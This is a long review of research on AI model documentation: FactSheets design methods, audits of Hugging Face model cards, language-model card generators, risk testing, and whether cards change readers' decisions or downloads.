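Richards and colleagues developed their method while writing FactSheets for nearly two dozen models. It borrows from user-centred design, in which designers study the people who will use a product and then test drafts on them. A small FactSheets team runs the process and goes back and forth between producers and consumers.

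| Step | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Know the consumers | The team asks readers about their work, decisions and expertise | A fact is worth collecting only if somebody needs it |
| 2. Know the producers | The team asks developers what they know and could record | Tools can record some facts, but others are only in one person's head |
| 3. Create a template | The team turns the needs into questions and groups them | Producers need questions they can understand and answer briefly |
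| 4. Fill it in | The team tries to answer the questions itself | This exposes bad questions before they waste other people's time |
| 5. Have producers fill it in | Each person answers for their own part of the lifecycle | No single person knows all the facts |
| 6. Evaluate it with consumers | Readers go through the FactSheet while imagining their own work | Only they can tell whether it would help |
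| 7. Make other templates | The team repeats the process for other audiences | Other readers make other decisions |

The method's instructions use two invented people, a data scientist called Priya and a model validator called Carmen, who checks Priya's model before anyone deploys it. In step 1, the team asks Carmen what she does now, what she will decide with the FactSheet, and which facts matter most to her. The first two questions, about her work, are probably more useful than the third, because she might just say "accuracy" when asked what she wants to know. But if she describes the last model she rejected, she might mention that some of the test data had also been in the training data, and the team would learn to document any overlap.

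In step 2, the team similarly asks Priya what she did that nobody else knows about. It preferably asks about a recent or especially difficult model, because people remember particular cases better than they describe their work in general. It also asks whether she and Carmen have ever talked about what Carmen needs.

In step 6, Carmen lists what is missing, unnecessary or confusing in a real FactSheet. She then ranks all the information by importance, including the missing items. Without a ranking, the easiest response to every request is to add another field, and the document grows until readers struggle to find what they need.

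Step 7 exists because the same model can need two different documents. Richards and colleagues made a ten-question FactSheet template for a public catalogue of models, where software developers want to know what goes into a model, what comes out and when it performs poorly. One model in the catalogue detects objects in photographs. Suppose a developer uses it in a city service that finds graffiti and broken glass in residents' phone photos and sends a repair crew. The catalogue FactSheet wasn't written to answer the questions of the city's ethics board. The board would ask whether someone could trace a photo to the phone's owner. It might also ask whether the model performs poorly on crowded streets, so that richer and emptier neighbourhoods get more repairs.

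Richards and colleagues admit that this takes longer than having one person write a template. They suggest starting with a half-hour conversation with one person in each role.

### Following one model through the process

The 2022 evaluation by Piorkowski and colleagues is a case study of a healthcare AI organisation that tried the method over three months on four models:

- Model A helps investigators of fraud in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to find the relevant parts of insurance policies.
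- Model B predicts the risk of death for a hospital stay and was already in its 21st version.
- Model C, still in development, identifies patients at risk of surgical complications.
- Model D looks for groups of people whose health would probably improve if their social circumstances did.

The researchers held 17 interviews with 16 people. Six belonged to the teams that made the FactSheets, and one of them was interviewed twice, about models B and C. The other ten were consumers, seven for model A and three for model B. Models C and D had only draft FactSheets by then, so the researchers could not interview their consumers.

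For Model A, the first model, the data scientist tried to save time by skipping step 1 and basing a FactSheet on an example from IBM's website. When the team showed it to readers, much of it was wrong for them, and the team "rewrote quite a lot of it". After that, the other teams talked to readers first. Three of the six team members, including Model A's data scientist, later named step 1 as the most important.

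The lead software architect on model A also wanted to know how long everything should take. The website didn't explain this, so he drew up a six-week schedule for the teams that followed. They also changed the order of work, showing each part of a FactSheet to the relevant readers as soon as it was ready instead of waiting to test the finished document. Team members liked bringing readers a filled-in draft because they could then discuss corrections instead of inventing content on the spot. On average, each FactSheet went through only two rounds with its readers.

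The published version of model A's template has 25 fields in five groups: overview, intended use, data and model, performance, and usage considerations. Some are standard, such as training data and contact details. Others came out of the process, including ratings of the model's maturity and the data and technology needed to run it. One field lists the conditions under which people should stop using the model. Another describes how the model differs from competing products, which the sales side evidently asked for, though few regulators would.

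### What the teams gained, and what it cost

Piorkowski and colleagues asked team members whether the method had helped in six ways. They count seven responses because one person answered for two models. Separating model A from the others brings out a pattern that the totals hide:

| Did the method help to... | Model A (2 responses) | Models B to D (5 responses) | Total yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make documentation more consistent? | 2 | 5 | 7 |
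| Evaluate its usefulness? | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Identify new needs? | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Create useful documentation? | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Improve documentation practices? | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Identify new consumers? | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only the model A team found readers it hadn't thought of before. The later teams started from model A's template and may already have known who their readers were. But a team with a ready-made template also has less reason to look for new readers, which is a risk of reusing one. With so few responses, either explanation is possible.

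Team members spent between 6 and 24 hours on each FactSheet, including meetings, and the difficulty they mentioned most often was finding time with readers. Piorkowski and colleagues write that others in the organisation could reuse the template "with very little additional work". The hours only partly support this. The FactSheet for model A took two people 39 hours in total. Model B's took three people 33 hours with the template already available, and one person spent 24 hours on model C's, which wasn't finished. Model D's took only 6 to 8 hours, but it wasn't finished either. Much of this time presumably went on finding and writing down facts, which people still have to do when they have a template. The figures also exclude the readers' time.

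Nine of the ten readers found the FactSheet better than their earlier documents. They rated it highly for completeness, clear vocabulary, layout and other qualities. Several said it would save them meetings, or that they could copy its wording into material for clients. The tenth, who dealt with model B's customers, already knew the existing documentation and saw no benefit in more. Piorkowski and colleagues call her "a bit of an outlier". That is fair for this group, but most experienced users of a mature model may be in her position.

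### What was still missing

Seven of the ten readers could still name things they wanted, despite their high marks:

| Reader | Model | Examples of what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | A | Where customers already use the model, prices, demonstrations |
| Regulatory specialist | A | Known risks, steps taken to reduce them, how to interpret the metrics |
| Customer-facing employee | A | What the metrics mean for the business, good and bad ranges |
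| Business analyst | A | Good and bad ranges for the metrics |
| Researcher | A | Data sources, cleaning and limitations, definitions of bias |
| Data scientist | A | Past evaluations, customer feedback, ways to improve the model |
| Customer-facing employee | B | Results for the particular customer |
| Domain expert | A | Nothing |
| Consultant, database administrator | B | Nothing |

The business analyst understood roughly what the scores measured but asked, "What's a good range? What's a bad range?" As with the IBM consultant's slides on precision and recall, the answer depends on the consequences of errors. A search tool that returns many irrelevant passages may be fine for a fraud investigator with plenty of time but useless for one with fifty cases a week.

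The regulatory specialist's list is more worrying. The specialist couldn't find the known risks or what anyone had done about them, even though the template already had fields for bias and for conditions in which the model performs poorly.

Piorkowski and colleagues suggest that two rounds with readers may have been too few, or that the teams left things out to keep the FactSheet short. They also suggest that their questions about quality made readers notice gaps they hadn't seen. If so, high ratings from readers are weak evidence that a document is complete, and teams should ask readers about specific kinds of gap.

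They also conclude that detailed needs are unlikely to overlap between roles, but their own list contains several overlaps. The product manager and the data scientist both wanted to know where the model was in use, and three readers wanted more on how it differed from competitors. Each model also usually had only one reader per role, so nobody can tell which requests came from the role and which from the person.

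### Was it the method, or just having one document?

The three researchers who conducted the interviews and interpreted the answers had all helped devise the method they were evaluating. Participants may have held back criticism out of politeness to its inventors. They judged quality by their own impressions, and nobody checked whether a reader understood the FactSheet correctly or made a better decision with it.

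The lack of a comparison group matters most, because any decent single document would have provided much of what people praised. The organisation's facts had been scattered over reports, spreadsheets and people's memories. One reader described asking a colleague, who asked another colleague, who sent "some old weird spreadsheet". Gathering everything in one place would fix that even if nobody had interviewed the readers first. Consistency, the one benefit that all seven responses mentioned, fits this explanation well.

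The rewritten draft for model A is the best evidence for talking to readers. The same person wrote a draft before talking to readers and another after, and the first one failed. But this is only one case, and the first draft followed an example written for another purpose, so a draft based on a good healthcare template might have needed much less rewriting. The new fields are also some evidence, since the team probably would not have thought of all of them alone.

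The study showed that data scientists and engineers without training in user-centred design can follow the method. This was its first research question, and answering it didn't require a comparison group. It is much less clear whether the method works for people outside an organisation, because none of the ten readers was a patient, or a doctor or patient under investigation for fraud.

### Asking people who have never thought about it

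Step 1 depends on readers having a job to describe. Members of the public often have no such job, and may not know that an algorithm is involved in a decision about them.

The UK government faced this problem when it designed a standard for public bodies to publish information about their algorithms. According to *What is our new algorithmic transparency standard* (2021), a post on the Data in government blog, officials first grouped suggestions from outside experts and checked whether public bodies already collected that information. This is close to steps 1 and 2 of IBM's method. They then commissioned a study of ordinary citizens.

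BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) reports that study. The research company recruited 36 people, 32 of whom finished, for about four weeks of online tasks and discussion groups. At the start, few participants knew that public bodies used algorithms. They learned about algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing, then designed their own information pages.

They wanted every category of information to be public, but expected to read it only if something went wrong. They thought journalists and researchers would check it for them. So they divided the information into two tiers. People affected by a high-risk algorithm should receive a description of it, its purpose and a way to ask questions. Everything else, from data sets to risks, could go on a website for anyone interested, with technical details at the bottom of the list. Asking only whether each category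 should be public would not have shown a team what to put first.

Surveys that ask people to rate a list can make everything on it look important. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Respondents rated the importance of 13 kinds of information, such as sources, privacy policies and independent audits, from 1 to 5. No group gave any of them an average below 3.97. Differences were much clearer when respondents could choose only three for a particular task. In an everyday, low-stakes case, 74% chose an explanation and 6% chose an independent audit.

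Their choices also depended on the task. In the everyday case, 12% of ordinary users chose information about what the system should not be used for, but 44% chose it when the question was about health. Among builders, the share who picked at least one item about oversight or governance, such as audits or training data, rose from 56% to 77% in the second scenario, where they had to choose between AI models. Policymakers' choices barely shifted toward oversight or governance, but their second task was to judge a chatbot's answer, which isn't a regulatory decision. Both the stakes and the task changed between scenarios, so the survey can't separate their effects. Still, it supports asking readers about a specific decision instead of relying on their job titles.

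Smith and colleagues found that the three groups rated importance almost equally, at 82 to 84 out of 100. But users said that, on average, 47% of the items were available in a tool they used, compared with 65% for builders. The researchers see this gap as a sign of whose needs shape the documents, but acknowledge that builders may also know where to look. Only 32% of users had heard of or used model cards, compared with 76% of builders. These figures leave out people who answered "don't know", and 121 of the 400 didn't know whether anyone had independently audited their tool. A company that sees a gap like this should first check whether the information exists but people can't find it.

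### Questions people don't know to ask

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people with little or no experience of AI ask questions about an AI system. The participants included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retirees and care workers. Half considered an algorithm that the Austrian employment agency had developed to predict whether job-seekers would find work, and the others considered a wristband that detects falls. Each person had to vote on whether to adopt the system. Before voting, they could question a researcher for 15 minutes, then for another 15 minutes with the help of a list of questions that AI developers and designers had suggested in earlier research.

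Before they saw the list, people asked why anyone wanted the system, how it would change the relationship between counsellor and job-seeker, or whether you could shower with the wristband. They also asked about errors and limitations. Most questions about data, and all questions about how reliable the predictions were, came only after people saw the list. Some people copied questions from it word for word and then had to ask what the questions meant. One participant didn't understand what it meant to "train" a system on data.

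The prompted questions are hard to interpret. Reliability surely matters to someone whose support depends on a prediction, so the list may have revealed a real need. But people will also read out questions from a list just because it is there. Several participants said at the end that they still hadn't understood something important but couldn't say what it was. Schmude and colleagues call these gaps "blind spots". A team won't find them through interviews alone. It could combine what readers ask for with what experts think they should know, and then check whether the information the experts suggested affects any of the readers' decisions.

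Reuel and colleagues did something like this for documents about AI test results. They took 730 recommendations from 52 papers, then interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff at nine organisations in early 2026. They used the interviews to separate items that people couldn't do their work without from those that were merely useful. Asking people whether they could work without an item is better than asking how important it is, since it forces them to think about what would happen if it weren't there.

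### When readers and producers want different things

Technical people often design the documents that regulators receive. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) describes a digital tool for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. When the designers presented their first concept to a mixed audience, only the technical people really understood it. The designers then added a simpler route through the tool that showed regulators the results and which tests had taken place. Model A's first draft led to the same lesson at about the same stage.

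Teams may consult people in this way less often than official advice suggests. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 practitioners and ten interviews, and describes "disconnects" between the guidance and what commercial teams do.

Consulting readers doesn't help much if the producer has reasons not to answer their questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, adapted the FactSheet into 23 open questions for companies that sell them AI. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, interviewed nine people on the vendors' side and ten in government. Many officials wanted to use the form to judge quality and risk. Vendors often saw it as a chance to advertise, partly because the coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry. They also worried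 that competitors would read what they disclosed.

The officials didn't all want the same thing either. One was "always thinking about training data", while another didn't care how a system worked as long as it solved the problem. Interviews in step 1 would reveal these differences, and separate templates could address them. The conflict with vendors is harder to resolve, because a vendor who publicly admits a weakness may lose the sale. At the healthcare organisation, producers and readers were mostly on the same side, and a data scientist lost nothing by admitting a weakness to a colleague.

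Some vendors couldn't answer because they build on another company's model and don't know what data went into it. Asking them in step 2 would at least show the buyer that the question has to go to the company that made the model.

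## What do developers document in practice, and what do they leave out?

Developers usually document how they built a model, but they are much less likely to document how well it works, where it fails or what harm it could do. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download. Each model's files are kept in a repository, and the site displays the repository's introductory text as the "model card". Nobody checks whether this text follows the format Mitchell and colleagues proposed.

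### Hugging Face in October 2022

The best-known survey, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), covered 74,970 model repositories as of October 1, 2022. Only 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a model card, although the paper's text also gives 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers used software to detect each section by its keywords. Any mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact.

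| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Since fewer than half of the repositories had a card at all, only about 7% of them had a limitations section.

Many of the sections that did exist were not very informative. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was "not intended for production". Such a statement warns readers without identifying a specific problem. Across all cards, only 30% of limitations sections discussed limits of the data and 27% discussed limits of the model. Evaluation sections tended to give one result for the whole test set, without separate results for different groups.

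The figure for environmental impact overstates how often people write that section. Of the 639 cards that include it, 542 had text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that train a model for the user and write part of its card. A person may have written the section on the other 97, or 0.3% of all cards.

The tools can report emissions because they run the training themselves. Someone who writes the card months later has to reconstruct the figures. Suppose eight chips, each drawing 400 watts, ran for 100 hours and used 320 kilowatt-hours. That would produce 128 kg of CO2 on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, but only 16 kg on a cleaner grid that emits 0.05 kg. A developer who can't remember which data centre ran the training could be wrong by a factor of eight.

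### What later audits found

Later audits differ widely on how often model cards cover risks and limitations, mainly because they examined different cards and counted different things. *RiskRAG* (Pooja S. B., 2025) reports that only 14% of model cards mention risks, and that 96% of those copy from a small set of cards. By these figures, about six cards in a thousand contain original text about risks. Some copying is reasonable, since developers often publish modified versions of other people's models and the original warnings may still apply. But the modifications can create new risks that the copied text doesn't cover.

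*Learning From the Best* (2026) describes a keyword check of 18 cards for popular models, which found content about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. The sample is small, and these topics cover more than limitations alone.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest recent audit. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, including its data, licence and documentation. The researchers used software to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The software found a licence for 73% of the models, training or reference datasets for 39%, limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%.

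The limitations figure is close to the one from 2022, but practice may still have changed because the two studies measured it differently. Liang and colleagues searched for keywords, while Erfan and colleagues counted what a tool extracted, and the tool may have missed facts in ordinary prose. Erfan and colleagues' average completeness score of 54 out of 100 also makes the documentation look more complete than it is, because the software filled in every required field for every model. No model scored below 46.6.

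Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) studied a smaller sample more closely in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. They checked 132 documents against 22 yes/no questions based on the original model card proposal. The sample included 50 model cards from Hugging Face, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub documents that did not mention model cards. Eighteen of the 22 topics appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% of the documents described uses to avoid, and 35% discussed ethics or bias at all. Fewer than 10% gave a measurement to support what they said about ethics.

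On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much of this information as the GitHub documents that never mentioned model cards, so calling a document a model card seems to have achieved little by itself. Bhat and colleagues also found no significant difference between the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and the next 270. Liang and colleagues did find higher rates for the top 100, but the two results are compatible because Liang's team compared popular models with all the others, while all 370 models in Bhat's comparison were popular.

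A yes/no question can't measure how useful an answer is. One card described its model only as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model". From this, a reader learns the language but not whether the model can handle slang or legal prose. By contrast, Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces in images, warns that the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in dim light. A shop owner could use this warning to decide where to hang a camera.

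Even the longest model cards leave out the information Mitchell and colleagues most wanted. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) selected 48 cards of at least 1,000 words from the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face, with no more than one from each organisation. Of these, 44 had no results for combinations of groups, such as older women, and 13 had nothing on ethical considerations. Some omissions may be appropriate, since results by age and sex make little sense for a model that predicts machine failures, but this is unlikely to explain most of them.

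Model cards tend to describe how a model was built and tested more fully than its risks or maintenance. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. The cards often mentioned safety, bias and limitations but rarely discussed them in depth. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten real cards with 43 ethical requirements drawn from guidelines and documentation frameworks. All ten explained the quality of the data, training process or results. None explained how the developers would keep the model accurate over time, although ten of the 26 guidelines included this requirement. Five of the ten cards came from a list that earlier researchers had praised, so typical cards are probably worse.

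### Why developers leave things out

An audit can't show why a section is missing. The developer may have tested nothing, found a fault and kept quiet about it, or never got round to writing the section. Evidence about the likely reasons comes from interviews and from people's experience of writing the documents.

Time is the most obvious obstacle to documentation. For an experiment on whether model cards affect downloads, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research wrote detailed cards for 42 models that had little or no documentation. Liang and colleagues report that each card took about 40 minutes. That is little time for a company, but a lot for a hobbyist who publishes dozens of models. The 40 minutes also covered only writing down what an expert could find out about someone else's model. Testing the model on another group of people would take much longer.

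Developers also get little from writing a good model card, because most of the benefit goes to people they don't know. Bhat and colleagues point out that teams often prioritize getting a product to market. At least four of the 50 Hugging Face cards in their sample existed only because Hugging Face staff had written them for the models' creators.

Other facts go unrecorded during experiments. Data scientists often work in computational notebooks, which mix code, results and comments and quickly become messy as people try one idea after another. In interviews with Nahar and colleagues, practitioners said that missing documentation led to hidden assumptions and forgotten decisions. The IBM data scientist who could no longer easily explain how 25 columns became 12 had the same problem.

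Some developers don't want to publish weaknesses they know about. The vendors who filled in FactSheets for US governments worried about competitors, and Toma and colleagues cite a study in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented. It is hard to tell how common this is, since people who hide faults are unlikely to admit it to an interviewer.

Finally, developers may not know who will read the card. Hugging Face's user research found that the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. Developers can describe the training process without thinking about readers, but to say what the model is unsuitable for, they have to imagine what other people might try to do with it. Most of the IBM developers who wrote FactSheets couldn't picture their readers.

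### Prompts inside the developer's notebook

Prompting developers while they work may help if they forget facts or don't think of certain questions. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, which shows the sections of a model card beside the notebook. It explains each section when the user points at its title, links to good examples and lists the empty sections when the user exports the card. Users can also link a section to the code it describes, to find that code quickly when the model changes.

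The researchers tested DocML with 16 people who had used notebooks and shared at least one model. They told all 16 about model cards, then had eight work with the tool and eight without it. Each participant received a notebook and an incomplete card that contradicted the notebook in three places. Participants had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card, then another 20 to build a new model and update the card.

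| | With DocML (8 people) | Without (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Added something about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Kept the notebook and card consistent when editing | 6 | 2 |
| Planted contradictions fixed, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

The ethics result is encouraging but weak. The groups were so small that a difference of three people to none could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2 on Fisher's exact test). One of the three had no access to DocML until the end of the second task because of a technical fault. The three wrote mostly basic points, such as that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs.

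DocML did not help people find existing errors. The clearer benefit came from storing the model card inside the notebook, so people stopped maintaining two different versions of the same text. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment couldn't show whether prompts work when developers haven't just been reminded about model cards. A prompt would also do little to make developers disclose something they have a reason to withhold.

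### Can a language model write the card?

Other researchers want to spare developers from writing model cards. Toma and colleagues built a system called MCGenie and tested it on their 48 models with long cards. They removed the existing card from each repository, then gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files, any associated research paper and a standard template. They instructed Gemini to cite a source for each piece of information and to write "Insufficient information" where the files had no answer.

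Two language models then checked the facts in each section against the source files, and a third settled any disagreement. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%). In each of the other 22, they judged one to three sections wrong. That is only about 2% of all sections, but a reader doesn't know which ones. No person confirmed these judgments, and the models sometimes marked a section wrong because they had not received the file it cited.

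About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% were guesses, including one guess, based on a model's name, that it specialised in a language. Some errors began in the sources. The configuration file for the language model BLOOM gives its vocabulary as 250,880 items, but the paper gives 250,680, and software can't tell from the documents alone which is right.

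The sections MCGenie left blank are as informative as its errors. It could not find a licence for 25 of the models, although only 14 of the original cards lacked one, presumably because some developers had recorded the licence mainly in the card. Research papers were the most important source. When Toma and colleagues withheld the paper for the 26 models that had one, MCGenie left the performance measures section empty for 21 of them and could not provide the developers' reasons for choosing their training data for any of them.

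The benchmark MetaGAI tests how well language models write cards from a research paper alone. To create reference cards, Zhang and colleagues matched 2,541 papers with their GitHub and Hugging Face pages. One language model found the passages relevant to each field, three others wrote drafts, and a larger one checked the drafts against the sources and combined them. The researchers then compared cards written by ten models with these references. Language-model judges gave the best model an average quality rating of 4.55 out of 5 for its model cards, but it left out 21% of the fields in the reference cards. Across all ten models, the cards averaged more than 70% of the expected fields for basic model details but less than half for ethics and maintenance.

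These scores depend on references that language models also wrote. Two doctoral students who rated a sample of the references agreed only moderately (correlation 0.44). Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the three drafting models agreed closely about ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained so little that all three wrote similar placeholder text. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a card is right.

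IBM researchers have automated the documentation of benchmarks instead of models. Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-BenchmarkCard*, describe three steps:

1. **Extraction:** software collects information about a benchmark from a catalogue, its Hugging Face page and its research paper.
2. **Composition:** a language model fills in the BenchmarkCards template, and another tool adds likely risks from a standard list.
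3. **Validation:** a language model splits the card into small statements. For each one, the system retrieves evidence from the sources and calculates a score from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (supported), with about 0.5 for claims it can't verify. It then rewrites the low-scoring parts or sends them to a person.

Hofmann and colleagues report no accuracy figures, but they give a good example of how the third step can catch false statements but miss misleading omissions. If a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish, with a few questions in Portuguese, a card that lists only Portuguese as its language would pass because the statement is supported.

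MCGenie and the models in the MetaGAI test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes and overlook less. But better models can't recover facts that nobody recorded. If a developer dropped 13 columns of data and never wrote down why, the reason exists only in that person's memory. A generator should leave such fields blank, but it may fill them with something plausible instead.

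Toma and colleagues saw this with a second tool, MCTidy, which was meant only to rearrange existing cards. It added or misread content in 10% of sections, most often those on intended users and ethical considerations. In ten cards, it copied the template's instructions for the ethics section as if they were the section's content. An audit that searched for an ethics heading would have counted those cards as complete.

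### Measuring the finished model

Even a complete model card may be inaccurate. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper, cites research that found a gap between developers' performance claims and how models performed in independent use. One response is to retest the model instead of relying on its documentation.

Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, propose testing a finished model for risks when an organisation has no access to its developers or records. They compare this to a home inspection, in which an expert assesses a house without knowing how the builders worked. The assessor must at least be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. Access to the training data would allow more thorough tests.

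They identify five kinds of risk that existing measures can at least partly capture: poor performance, unfair treatment of groups, leaks of personal data, vulnerability to manipulated inputs, and decisions that nobody can explain. The measures should give the same result whoever applies them and work on different types of model, so that buyers can compare products.

Choosing a measure is hard because there are more than 70 for fairness alone, and they can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 30 of 100 in another. A model that approves exactly those who would repay makes no errors in either group, but it approves the first group twice as often. It would pass a test for equal error rates but fail one for equal approval rates. Someone also has to decide what result is acceptable. New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools requires an independent bias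 audit but sets no pass mark.

Combining the results into one score loses more information. A model that scores 95 on four risks and 20 on privacy averages 80, the same as a model that scores 80 on all five. Piorkowski and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend several measures alongside information that can't be expressed as numbers. Their paper proposes a concept but doesn't test it, so it can't show how well such assessments would work.

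Measurement could still fill some of the gaps that the audits found, though by no means all of them:

| Missing from the card | Could tests of the finished model supply it? |
|---|---|
| Error rates for particular groups | Yes, with enough correctly labelled cases from each group |
| Performance on a buyer's own data | Yes, and probably better than the card could |
| Leaks of personal data | Partly: a successful attack proves a leak, but a failed one doesn't rule it out |
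| Energy used | For running the model, but not for training it |
| Where the training data came from, and whether people consented | No |
| Uses the developers considered unsafe, and why | No, although tests may reveal some of the same dangers |
| Who will maintain the model | No |

The assessor may also need some of the missing facts to interpret the tests. A hospital that tests the X-ray model on a public collection of scans will overestimate its accuracy if the developers trained it on the same scans. If nobody recorded which scans the developers used, the hospital may have no way to find out.

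## Does documentation change what its readers do?

Readers usually like good documentation. Healthcare staff, for example, praised their FactSheets. Documentation can also make readers trust a system more, but there is very little evidence that it helps them make better decisions. Few researchers have tested this, perhaps because they would first have to establish which decision was right.

Suppose the card for the X-ray model includes a warning that developers tested the model on very few children. A hospital manager has to notice this warning, and then understand that the accuracy on the card may not hold for children. The card may also change how much she trusts the model, and she could trust it more just because it has a card, without ever reading the warning. But patients benefit only if she makes a better decision, such as keeping the model out of the children's ward. *Understanding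 and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) similarly distinguishes between noticing an ethical problem, analysing it and acting on it, in the case of engineers who prepare training data.

### Do readers notice and understand it?

Many people never see the documentation. Only about a third of the users that Smith and colleagues surveyed had heard of or used model cards. One expert interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) wondered how many people at work would read a whole card in advance, since some open the documentation only when they run into a problem. By then they have probably already chosen the model.

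People can also miss things in a document they are looking at. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed 16 practitioners a label for AI models that resembles the European Union's energy labels. Several didn't notice that the icons' colours meant anything until they saw a second label.

Crisan and colleagues wanted to make model cards useful to analysts who use AI models at work but have no formal training in machine learning. They first interviewed ten experts, all of whom doubted that such analysts would understand an ordinary card or know how to act on it. They then built an interactive card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Readers can type in their own sentences, upload their own data, or see how the model performs on sentences about race or gender. The card also warns them when a group contains too few sentences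 for a reliable result. One expert had thought the model did well on a group until they saw how small it was.

Of the 20 analysts who tried the interactive card, 18 found it easier to read and understand than the ordinary card, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four complained of too much information. Everyone saw the ordinary card first and then watched the researchers demonstrate their own interactive card, so the comparison favoured the new design. In the interviews, the researchers recorded what the analysts thought of the cards but did not measure whether they had understood the model correctly.

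Crisan and colleagues hope that interaction will encourage "productive skepticism", in which readers question what a model can do. This is plausible, because an analyst who types in "not bad at all" and sees the model classify it as negative learns something that a general warning about limitations might not convey. But to show that the scepticism is productive, researchers would have to check that analysts reject the model for unsuitable jobs and still use it for suitable ones.

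Making a model card easier to understand doesn't always make people trust the model more. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a longer one, but the short card made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. The length a company chooses might therefore depend on whether it wants to be understood or trusted.

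### Do better model cards attract more users?

The 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had cards averaging 521 words in 2022, compared with 191 for all cards. *Learning From the Best* also links documentation to popularity. These correlations don't show that good cards attract users, because developers of popular models have more reason to write good ones.

Liang and colleagues therefore tested the effect directly, using the 42 cards that one of them, the Hugging Face employee, had written. The models were among the 5,000 most downloaded, and each had either no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged almost 600 words. The team added 26 of them in the week of November 7, 2022, and the other 16 a week later. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. Another 92 models with similarly poor cards, which the team did not change,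 served as controls.

Downloads change for many reasons, so a simple comparison of before and after could give the cards credit for a general rise in traffic. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among the controls from the change among the models with new cards. If downloads rose by 15% for models with new cards and by 5% for the controls, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the cards. As an equation:

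Y = β₀ + β₁ · Treated + β₂ · After + β₃ · (Treated × After)

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average before the experiment, so that a few very popular models don't dominate the result. "Treated" is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for controls, and "After" is 1 for the weeks after the cards went up and 0 for those before. β₂ is the change among controls, and β₃ is the additional change among models that received a card.

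| | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads | 95% interval | Change among controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to 5.9% | +2.4% |
| Second batch | 16 | +29.0% | 10.6% to 47.5% | Not significant |

Downloads in the first batch rose no more than the controls' did, while downloads in the second rose by a large amount, and significantly more than the controls' (p = 0.01). Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because people download fewer models then. But Thanksgiving fell on November 24, within the three weeks after both batches, so it can't easily explain why only the second batch rose more than the controls.

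The first result is also more precise, with an interval only a fifth as wide. Across all 42 models, the average rise was about 12%, and nearly all of it came from the 16 models in the second batch. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a card can increase downloads, but not that it usually does.

Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that people were making better choices. Suppose a model's new card lists poor performance on medical text, and 100 hospital developers read this and choose another model. The card has helped them, but downloads fall by 100. If 150 other people download the model because its long card looks professional, downloads rise by 50 overall, and some of those people may have picked a model that doesn't suit them. Download counts also don't measure what people did with the model afterwards.

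### More information, more willingness to deploy

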